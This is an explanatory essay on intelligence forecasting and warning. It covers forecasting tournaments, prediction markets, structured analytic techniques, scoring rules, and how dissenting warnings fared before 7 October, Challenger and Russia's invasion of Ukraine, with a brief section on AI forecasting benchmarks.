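
| Forecasters | First week of the question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
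| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8 per cent, and teamwork cut the error of untrained people by 18 per cent. The gain from training is small, but few improvements would cost an institution less. Teams did better partly because members shared news and explained their reasoning. Time mattered as much as any method, since even untrained people working alone did better in the last week than trained teams had in the first.

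The superforecasters had about half the error of untrained individuals. If the first year's winners had only been lucky, many would have fallen back towards the average, but they stayed ahead. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same result two years in a row. Talent doesn't explain the whole lead, though, as superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. No comparable group of top performers stayed in ordinary teams, so the experiment can't show how much of the lead came from skill, from effort or from working with other good forecasters.

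The group then combined the individual forecasts into one, a step called aggregation. Its best formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to some forecasters, then moved the resulting average closer to 0 or 100 per cent. The last step makes sense because if ten people each have a different reason to put the chance of a coup at 70 per cent, their combined evidence justifies a higher figure. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the group's combined forecasts beat those of the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. These figures reflect training, teams, selection and aggregation together, so they don't show how much aggregation alone added.

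### Did the crowd beat analysts with secrets?

The Good Judgment Project became famous for a stronger claim, that its superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. The American intelligence agencies had a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded contracts on the outcomes of events and the price served as the forecast. On questions put to both the project and the market in 2013–14, the project's best combined forecast had an error score about a third lower than the market's.

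That forecast came from thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters. The volunteers' own prediction market beat the classified market by much less than that forecast did, so a good part of the advantage may have come from the formula. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise wording on its website added to the confusion. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found strong evidence that good forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts.

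Researchers also dispute whether the classified prediction market was more accurate than the agencies' own written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, concluded that it was. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five other analysts each read some of them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Before reading each report, the analysts also made their own forecast on the same question. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data.

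| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, updated at the end | 0.150 |

Readers whose own forecasts were high tended to infer high forecasts from the reports (the correlation was 0.52), so the third row may reflect the readers' views as much as the reports' content. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, although they worked alone. Mandel seems right to conclude that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from the market, and to propose giving the same questions to analysts who use each method. The result still counts against vague reports, because a minister has to infer forecasts from them as those five readers did, usually with less expertise.

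### Do structured techniques help?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the error over Iraq, reformers wanted analysts to follow set procedures to guard against bias. In 2004 Congress required American agencies to use such structured techniques, and British agencies adopted them too. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts draw a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, rate how well each item fits each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

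Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to stop people from noticing only what supports their first idea, but its scoring leaves out supporting evidence altogether. Suppose four of five reports fit a military exercise very well and the fifth strongly contradicts it. The same reports hardly bear on an invasion, except for one that mildly contradicts it. ACH would rank the invasion first. It also includes no guidance on base rates.

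In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work however they liked. Both groups had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They had the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and age, and how common each trait was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the best answer was the tribe he had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to.

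| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the size of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working* | 64% | 100% |

*Among those whose working could be compared with their conclusion.

ACH made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed its central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each explanation, so the study tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training. With so few participants, it could have missed a fairly large benefit or harm. The puzzle was also artificial, though Dhami and colleagues reasonably answer that a method which doesn't help with tidy evidence is unlikely to help with messy evidence.

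Reformers may also have focused on the wrong problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that British analysts in the experiments on ACH showed little of the bias the method was designed to reduce. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) cautions that warning analysts about overconfidence may make them underconfident. It adds that the agencies pay almost no attention to noise, the random error that makes equally good analysts disagree.

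Averaging analysts' estimates reduces noise. The 50 analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe, and their estimates missed by 23 percentage points on average. Stating 25 per cent for every tribe would have missed by only 13.5. Many analysts had given probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent, and correcting this reduced the average error to 15 points. Averaging all 50 corrected answers reduced it to 9. Much of that last gain arose because averaging pulls any set of guesses towards the middle, but the combined answer also ranked the tribes better. A structured technique may still be worth using because it lets a manager see how an analyst reached a conclusion. A service can test for both this benefit and accuracy before it makes a technique compulsory.

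### Official platforms and AI forecasters

The classified American prediction market ran from 2010 to 2020. Its users chose their questions, updated their forecasts when they liked and learned how they had scored. Analysts who write reports don't normally do any of these things. But a classified market can admit few traders, so its prices can go stale. The agencies also never made its forecasts a regular part of their reporting. To find out why, Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). The interviewees described bureaucratic politics, decision makers who had little interest in probabilities, and people who did not know what such platforms could do.

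Britain opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Members give probabilities directly instead of trading. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) reports that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the platform's first year. These figures measure participation, and the government has published little evidence on whether any forecast changed a minister's decision. A platform is more likely to influence decisions if the officials who face them write the questions and if the forecasts appear in papers ministers already read.

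AI models can now answer such questions in minutes. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, tests them on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the answers can't be in their training data. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The best models were already more accurate than the general public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so an institution should run its own comparison before assuming that either people or models are more accurate. Models are most obviously useful for updating forecasts on the hundreds of routine questions that no team of analysts has time to revisit every day.

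### Rare events

All of these methods need outcomes, and the worst dangers supply very few. Suppose Anna thinks the neighbour has a 3 per cent chance of invading in any year, and Ben thinks 1 per cent. Fifty years pass without an invasion. Such a run has a 22 per cent chance if Anna is right (0.97⁵⁰) and a 61 per cent chance if Ben is right (0.99⁵⁰), so the evidence favours Ben by only about 2.8 to 1:

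(0.99 / 0.97)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.8

Someone who began with no preference between them should now be about 74 per cent sure of Ben's figure. A single invasion in the next year would favour Anna by 3 to 1 and cancel the evidence from the fifty years. The evidence would favour Ben by 20 to 1 only after about 147 peaceful years. The service could instead watch 30 borders for five years, provided that their risks are similar and one war doesn't set off another.

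A surprise can also make good forecasters score worse than bad ones. One tournament question asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the halved scale used above, trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66.

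A service can learn more by scoring forecasts of the steps that lead to a rare event. Anna's 3 per cent might combine a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour mobilises in a given year with a 15 per cent chance that it invades if it does (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03). Over fifty years she would expect about ten mobilisations, enough to expose a bad estimate of the first probability, though the second would still rest on ten cases at most. Analysts can also forecast fuel deliveries, cancelled leave or the movement of field hospitals over the next month, and get dozens of results a year. Good scores on these questions show that the analysts understand the neighbour's army, but not that they know how its ruler will make the final choice, and the service should say so when it quotes their record.

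### What forecasters gain by shading

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. An analyst who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she says 90 per cent. But most forecasters also care about what people think of them.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, explains how this can distort forecasts. Suppose everybody expects inflation of 2 per cent, and an economist has private evidence that points to 6. She trusts both equally, so her honest forecast is 4. If she gives it, listeners who assume she is honest will work out that her evidence pointed to 6. But she thinks 4 is the likeliest outcome, so her evidence will probably look too high. She would look better informed if listeners believed it had pointed to 4, so she forecasts 3, halfway between 4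 and the 2 that everyone expected. If listeners realise she is doing this, she can no longer fool them, but they can't work out everything she knows either, and her forecasts become less precise. The Canadian analysts' underconfidence on important questions fits this account, though it also fits ordinary caution.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a contest with a single prize, forecasters exaggerate how far they differ from the rest, because anyone who is right along with the others has to share the prize. A forecasting service that promotes the analyst with the best score each year will therefore encourage bold forecasts. It would do better to reward average scores over several years and to record each analyst's first estimate before managers or colleagues see it.

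Even the Brier score, which rewards honest forecasts in the long run, can discourage useful warnings. If the true chance of an invasion each year is 10 per cent, an analyst who says 10 will usually score worse than one who says 1, because in nine years out of ten there is no invasion. Over many years the first analyst will score better, but by an average of only 0.008 points a year. On average, the Brier score penalises saying 1 per cent when the true chance is 10 as much as saying 41 when it is 50, although the first mistake is far more likely to stop a minister from preparing.

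The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, penalises the first mistake almost nine times as heavily. It is better suited to warnings, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 per cent and is wrong, so a service that uses it has to ban forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent. The service can also ask the minister beforehand how likely an invasion would have to be for her to prepare, which depends on what preparing costs. If she says 5 per cent, reviewers should focus on whether the evidence put the risk above or below that figure, which they can do even in a year without an invasion.

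## How to get dissenting warnings to the top of an organisation

Suppose Anna, an intelligence analyst, thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a neighbouring country will invade this year, while her superiors think the chance is 2 per cent. The minister has said she would prepare at 5 per cent. If the service sends the minister only the agreed figure of 2 per cent, she will do nothing and may never learn that anyone disagreed. Something similar happened in Israel before 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked and killed about 1,200 people. After an earlier surprise attack in 1973, Israel had set up a unit to guard against such failures.

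### The plan Israel already had

In 2018, Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's plan to invade Israel, and in May 2022 it obtained a detailed version, which it codenamed "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most of the senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, not as something it could soon carry out. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and took no further measures. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

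According to Israel National News, the plan described an invasion by 4,000 fighters, but the army assumed Hamas could send about 70, and some 5,600 came. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, says he did not hear of the plan until late October 2023. Some senior officers who reviewed it in the last year did not know that its core dated from 2018. They might have taken it more seriously if they had known that Hamas had been developing it for years.

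Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One, known as "V.", served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. After studying Hamas's training, she emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that "It is no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that a colonel in the division had praised her analysis that summer but called part of the scenario imaginary and suggested waiting patiently.

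Her superiors believed that Hamas feared another war. An army official quoted by JNS said there had been no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?" In November 2025 a committee of experts under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, finished reviewing the army's own investigations. The committee found that army units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack (TRT World, *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*), but that the army had not raised its readiness.

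### The last night

On the evening of 5 October, Israeli SIM cards began to come on in Gaza. The domestic security service, Shin Bet, later found that its agents had dismissed this sign because a similar number had come on a year earlier, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to findings described by Israel National News, the head of Military Intelligence, Aharon Haliva, refused a request for a meeting about the cards as "unnecessary". On the evening of 6 October, intelligence officers reassured commanders that the same thing had happened many times before (The Jerusalem Post gives an hour-by-hour account). Several border observers, young women who watched the fence through cameras, also reported unusual activity that evening, according to Al Jazeera's *What does the report into Israeli military failures on October 7 say?*

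At 3.03 a.m. Shin Bet told the other security bodies, including the prime minister's National Security Council, that the signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". It also sent south a team that was far too small. According to Israel National News, commanders decided not to move tanks or scramble aircraft because they feared provoking Hamas, and nobody carried out an instruction to add an air-defence battery. The attack began at about 6.30 a.m.

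The earlier SIM cards were less reassuring than they seemed. Ynetnews reports that Hamas had come close to launching the plan at least twice in the previous two years, and that Israeli intelligence had not noticed. A sign that wasn't followed by an attack might have come from a drill, or from an attack that Hamas called off.

V. had not predicted a date, but believing her would have changed how officers read the signs that night. Suppose such signs are 50 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. An officer who thinks the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000 should raise that estimate to about 0.05 per cent, and can reasonably take no action. An officer who starts from 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 5 per cent, which is enough to justify waking the tank crews.

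### What the army and the government dispute

The army has admitted the failures described so far, but what Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu knew is disputed. In October 2023 he wrote in a post that he had received no warning that Hamas intended to go to war, and that all the security chiefs had told him it was deterred. He deleted the post and apologised, but the army's investigations confirm that its intelligence officers believed Hamas was deterred.

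Ynetnews reports that Netanyahu learned of the plan in 2018. In September 2026 Yedioth Ahronoth, citing unnamed security officials, reported that he had received warnings of a possible attack and had not called a meeting to discuss them. The Atlantic reported that Egypt's intelligence chief had secretly visited Israel 11 days before the 7 October attack to warn of it. Anews' *Netanyahu blocking inquiry into Oct. 7 events, says former Israeli intelligence officer* (2026) summarises both reports and notes that Egypt has not officially commented. Netanyahu's office denied receiving an Egyptian warning when the claim first surfaced in 2023.

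No investigation has yet had the power to settle this. Benson (2026) points out in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* that the army's inquiries did not examine decisions by politicians. A separate panel on Jericho Wall, led by the retired general Roni Numa, may investigate only military officials. In October 2026 Oren Solomon, who had led one of the army's investigation teams, complained to an Israeli radio station that the panel had published nothing in ten months. In remarks carried by Srugim, he alleged that it was protecting Gadi Eisenkot and Eyal Zamir, who were respectively chief of staff and head of Southern Command when the first version of the plan arrived. The claim about the panel's motives is his, but Zamir does have a conflict of interest, because he is now chief of staff and appointed the panel.

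Netanyahu's coalition wanted a committee with politically appointed members and argued that a state commission, whose members the judiciary selects, would be biased. After his bloc lost its majority in the October 2026 election, parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill from Eisenkot's party for a state commission. The commission would examine events since August 2014 and publish an interim report within a year, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission* (2026). By 1 December the bill had gone to committee and had to pass three more votes.

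### The devil's advocate unit

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise attack of 1973, found that the research division of Military Intelligence had become the state's only judge of threats. In response, according to Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel’s October 7 inquiry*, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry got stronger analysts of their own, and Military Intelligence got a devil's advocate cell called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite is plausible".

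In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, explained how the cell worked. Its experienced officers criticised the division's papers and wrote their own, which argued for unlikely and unwelcome possibilities even when no evidence pointed to them. They sent these directly to the head of Military Intelligence and the main decision makers. Analysts of any rank could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion.

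On paper, Israel therefore had both an official sceptic and a way to bypass superiors. Yet the army official quoted by JNS said that for years nobody had made a "systematic or significant effort" to challenge the strategy towards Hamas. The cell either did not press the point for long enough or pressed it without changing anything. It belonged to the same directorate as the analysts it criticised and used much of the same intelligence. Its papers were also easy to set aside because readers knew it would argue the opposite whatever the evidence.

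In the weeks before the attack, the army also set up red teams, groups assigned to argue against the prevailing belief that Hamas did not want a war. At the end of September 2023 they reported that they largely agreed with that belief, and their next conclusions were due in November. They might have reached a different conclusion if the army had included V., who had spent months assembling the evidence against it.

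One failure can't show that the cell was useless for fifty years, because it may have corrected other mistakes that never became public. But the failure was on exactly the kind of question the cell was created to ask.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an assigned critic can replace a sincere one. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), groups discussed a problem. Each group had a member who really disagreed, a member told to play devil's advocate, or no dissenter. Sincere dissent led the others to think more originally. The devil's advocate mostly prompted them to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

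*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with someone assigned to play devil's advocate. This was true whether the advocate's own opinion was unknown to the group, known to agree with the role or known to disagree with it. Not knowing what the advocate really thinks therefore doesn't fully explain why groups respond less to her.

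These experiments measured ideas in short discussions, not the accuracy of forecasts. A 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey came closer to an analyst's work. In groups of three, 201 employees and managers made a decision and chose what further information to read. Real disagreement within a group was better than a devil's advocate at keeping members from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

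An assigned critic can be better than none. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups of business students that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but enjoyed the work less. An institution should first look for someone who already disagrees and give her time to make her case. If it finds nobody, it can assign a critic.

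### Who has to prove what

A sincere dissenter can reach the right meeting and still be overruled because of the standard of proof. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They did not want to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

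NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since a ring had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, told the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster that engineers normally had to show a launch was safe, but the night before this one they had to prove it was not. The commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' objections.

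The engineers could have made a stronger case by including the flights with undamaged rings. All four launches below 66°F had shown damage, compared with only three of about 20 warmer ones. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later analysed the full record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) and estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F. A 13 per cent risk is more than enough to stop a launch if managers require proof that it is safe, but not if they require proof that it will fail.

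V. had a similar problem. Her superiors wanted signs that Hamas intended to attack, but nobody had to show that the border would hold if Hamas attacked. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says* that the army now plans to prepare for surprise attacks based on what an enemy can do rather than what it intends. This shifts the burden of proof away from the person giving the warning, but it is expensive because neighbours can do more harm than they intend. An institution can limit the cost by preparing this way only for dangers it could not recover from.

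### Choosing a design

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Tests a judgment even when nobody disagrees | Colleagues discount an opinion they know to be assigned |
| Red team | Gives several people time to build a full alternative | Members may share the assumptions they are supposed to test |
| Dissent in the final text | Shows the minister who disagrees and why | Summaries and speeches leave it out |
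| Channel past superiors | Carries a sincere warning quickly | Staff may fear using it, and the recipient can ignore it |
| Separate warning office | Makes one person responsible for raising unlikely dangers | Regional experts may know more, and may leave warning to the office |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and that groupthink had weakened their advice. It recommended that all four UK governments bring in red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge their emergency plans. The UK government supported red teaming and outside challenge in its January 2025 response. Outsiders have less reason to protect an old plan, which would have helped with a pandemic strategy built around influenza. But they won't know which junior official has already spotted the flaw, so they need the right to interview staff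 without managers present.

Recording a dissent in the final text, as with the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme, takes almost no effort, and an institution can protect it by requiring every summary to include it. Since 1971, State Department diplomats have also been able to bypass their superiors by sending dissenting cables to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who have to reply. On 13 July 2021, 23 members of the US embassy in Kabul used this channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, read the cable. The warning left time to do something, though not much, before Kabul fell on 15 August, and the evacuation was still chaotic.

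### The National Intelligence Officer for Warning

The United States tried a separate warning office for more than thirty years. It created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 1978, after Congress criticised the intelligence agencies' system for warning of crises. The officer had a small staff, looked for dangers that regional analysts might be missing, and could take a warning to senior officials without waiting for the agencies to agree.

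Charles Allen was the US national intelligence officer for warning in the summer of 1990, when Iraq was massing troops near Kuwait. On 25 July, according to Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's *The Generals' War* (1995), he put the chance of Iraqi military action at better than 60 per cent. Many officials still thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing, partly because Arab leaders had told them so. Iraq invaded on 2 August. Allen's post had worked as intended, since an unpopular warning reached the White House a week early, but he could not convince enough officials that it was right.

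The office of the Director of National Intelligence abolished the post in 2011, arguing that warning is every analyst's job. The argument has some merit. An analyst who has followed Iraq for ten years should recognise an unusual troop movement sooner than a generalist can, and she may pay less attention to warning if another office is responsible for it. A specialist who always raises alarms can also become as easy to ignore as a devil's advocate.

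In *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), John Gentry and Joseph Gordon argue for warning specialists because most analysts spend their days on current events and are reluctant to abandon views they have defended for years. A former American intelligence officer adds in The Cipher Brief that no office is responsible for turning warnings into preventive action. The evidence for specialists is inconclusive, since the United States was surprised both while it had a dedicated warning officer, on 11 September 2001, and after it abolished the post. But a duty shared by every analyst is hard to enforce, and one officer with a small staff costs little. An intelligence service could keep such an officer and require regional analysts to explain in writing why they disagree with the officer's warnings.

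### Checking whether dissent has any effect

A service can check whether its arrangements work by logging dissents. Each entry should give the dissenter's estimate, the official one, the date she first raised the dissent, the date the minister saw it, and what changed. Suppose the small country's analysts record 20 dissents in a year. If none of them changes the official estimate or leads to a new precaution, the procedure has probably become a formality. The service should also score both sides' forecasts once the outcomes are known. Managers who rejected 15 dissents may have been right, but not if the dissenters prove more accurate over several years. A year with no dissents is also a bad sign, and the service can use an anonymous survey to find out whether staff agreed with every judgment or were afraid to object.

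An intelligence service can measure how long a dissenting warning takes to reach the top. Israel's chief of staff learned of Hamas's detailed attack plan about 17 months after Military Intelligence obtained it. A service could set a limit of, say, three days for a serious dissent to reach the minister. It could test this twice a year by asking a junior analyst to submit a practice warning without telling her managers it is a test.

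The service also needs to track dissenters' careers. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to approve the Challenger launch, lost his position after he told the commission about the engineers' objections, and the company restored him only after members of Congress protested. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he left the company. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that Zamir gave V. a certificate of appreciation in October 2026 and praised her "intellectual courage", but by then everyone knew she had been right. Analysts deciding whether to speak up will learn more from what happens to a colleague who raised a well-argued alarm about an attack that never came. The service should therefore compare the promotions of all its dissenters, including those who were wrong, with those of colleagues of the same rank over five years.

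## How to persuade decision makers who doubt a warning

A decision maker can receive a warning in time and still not believe it. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British officials warned almost every government that would listen that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They briefed allies, flew to Kyiv and Moscow, and published secret intelligence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and the French and German intelligence services still doubted them almost until the invasion began. This is a good case for studying disbelief because the warning was early and detailed. Many other ignored warnings were late or vague, which makes it hard to tell why nobody acted.

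### From the build-up to the invasion

In April 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, as many as 80,000 by Ukrainian estimates, and called the buildup a surprise check of its forces. It did not invade then. That September it held a large exercise with Belarus, and British officials noticed that important units stayed behind with large stocks of ammunition.

By October American intelligence had what officials called "extraordinary detail" on Russian plans, including Moscow's belief that its army could take Kyiv in 72 hours. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) reports that about 90,000 Russian troops were again near the border by early November. President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to let Putin know what Washington knew. American officials also began to share specifics with Zelenskyy and European governments. Avril Haines, the Director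 of National Intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors in Brussels in November.

The public campaign began in early December with authorised leaks to the Washington Post, according to *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022), a critical account. The Post published satellite photographs and reported that Russia could attack early in 2022 with 175,000 troops. The White House still said that Putin had not made a decision.

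In January, according to a later Washington Post investigation, Burns told Zelenskyy in Kyiv that Russian troops planned to land at Hostomel airport, just outside the city. Public releases followed, which the historian Dan Lomas lists in *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, written for the London defence institute RUSI on the day of the invasion. The White House warned that Russia might stage a fake attack as a pretext for invading. On 22 January Britain exposed a plot to install a pro-Moscow leadership in Kyiv, and in February its defence ministry tweeted a map of likely invasion routes. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the talk of invasion "hysteria". On 18 February Biden said he was now convinced that Putin had decided to attack Ukraine, possibly including Kyiv (Michigan Public, 2022).

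Russia invaded on 24 February. French military intelligence had accepted the warning only the evening before. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, had reportedly told Burns there would be no invasion. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when it began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

### Four reasons for disbelief

Critics of the warnings often brought up Iraq, where the United States and Britain, which were also behind these warnings, had been wrong about banned weapons. That memory probably mattered more to politicians and the public than to intelligence officers. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, said the French had disagreed because of the harm a war would do to Russia, and he did not blame Iraq.

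A second difficulty was that the most persuasive evidence was secret. Anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite photographs, but a country may mass troops on a border either to invade its neighbour or to frighten it into concessions. Suppose an ally puts the chance of an invasion at 20 per cent, and that such a build-up is certain if Russia means to invade and 80 per cent likely if it is bluffing. Seeing the troops should raise the ally's estimate only to about 24 per cent. Learning of a sign that is six times as likely before a real attack as during a bluff, such as the movement of blood supplies to the front, should raise it from 20 per cent to 60.

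Evidence about Putin's intentions was harder still to share. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that the United States had probably intercepted messages among the growing number of people who had to carry out Putin's orders, rather than tapping Putin himself. Explaining this to 29 allies would have risked losing the source. On 3 February a State Department spokesman told reporters that Russia planned to film a fake attack. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, the spokesman in effect cited his own statement.

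Many sceptics also thought an invasion would be foolish. Burkhard said the French services had judged that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The services were right about the cost. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the services had assumed that Putin would weigh the costs as they did, an error analysts call mirror imaging. James Wirtz writes in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that leaders are hard to convince when an opponent's plan looks self-destructive, and that analysts too tend to dismiss such plans as "hare-brained".

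Zelenskyy also had reason to resist the warning because accepting it in public would do harm. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because it was causing panic in the markets. In August he told the Washington Post that warning Ukrainians openly would have cost the economy $7 billion a month from the previous October. This makes it hard to tell what he believed, since a president might urge calm whether or not he expected an attack. Ukraine did make some quiet preparations, but an intelligence adviser close to Zelenskyy said the president had believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

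### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The warning contained two forecasts, one about whether Russia would attack and one about how the attack would go. Hardly anyone got both right.

| Who | Judgment before the invasion | Where it was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British agencies | Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion and would probably win quickly | The invasion, and Kyiv as a target | Russia's strength and Ukraine's ability to resist |
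| French military intelligence | An attack was possible, but it would cost too much or wait for better weather | The cost | Putin's willingness to pay it |
| German foreign intelligence | In late January, that Russia was ready but had not decided | Russia's readiness | Its reported later view that there would be no invasion |
| Ukraine's leaders | A bluff, or an attack mainly in the eastern Donbas region | There was heavy fighting in the Donbas | The advance on Kyiv |

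The German position in January was close to the American one, since Washington was also saying that Putin had not decided. Their positions diverged in February.

Officials in Washington may have found the invasion easier to believe because they expected a quick Russian victory, and a plan that is likely to succeed needs no special explanation. Sceptics in Paris made the opposite mistake and treated the plan's weakness as evidence that nobody would carry it out. Both would have done better to ask what Putin thought would happen. American analysts had information that he expected Kyiv to fall within 72 hours. An analyst who wants to convince a sceptic can therefore agree that the plan is bad and then show why its author thinks it is good.

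The error about the war affected what help Ukraine received. In early February the top American general, Mark Milley, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within three days. If Ukraine's army was going to collapse that quickly, it would not have time to learn to use complex weapons, and Russia might capture them. Britain flew in about 2,000 light anti-tank missiles in January. The United States let Baltic states pass on American-made Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, but did not approve sending its own until after the invasion began. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. Doubts about escalation and Ukraine's training needs also held back aid, so a better forecast might have changed less than Berrier's critics assume. Still, a service that forecasts an attack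 should forecast the outcome separately, with its own probability and statement of confidence. Otherwise, readers who see strong support for the first forecast may trust the second just as much.

### What publishing the intelligence achieved

Lomas concludes that the releases helped counter Russian disinformation. If Washington describes a fake attack before Russia can stage it, viewers have a reason to doubt the film. The releases also let journalists and private analysts check the claims about troop movements against commercial photographs. The accuracy of the main warning improved the reputation of two intelligence communities whose credibility had suffered over Iraq for almost twenty years.

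Publishing the warnings did less to persuade doubtful governments before Russia invaded Ukraine. In late January Germany offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets. The invasion changed German policy, and two days later, on 26 February, Germany agreed to send anti-tank weapons and Stinger missiles. The warnings did give governments time to draft sanctions together, which is one reason the sanctions could be imposed within days.

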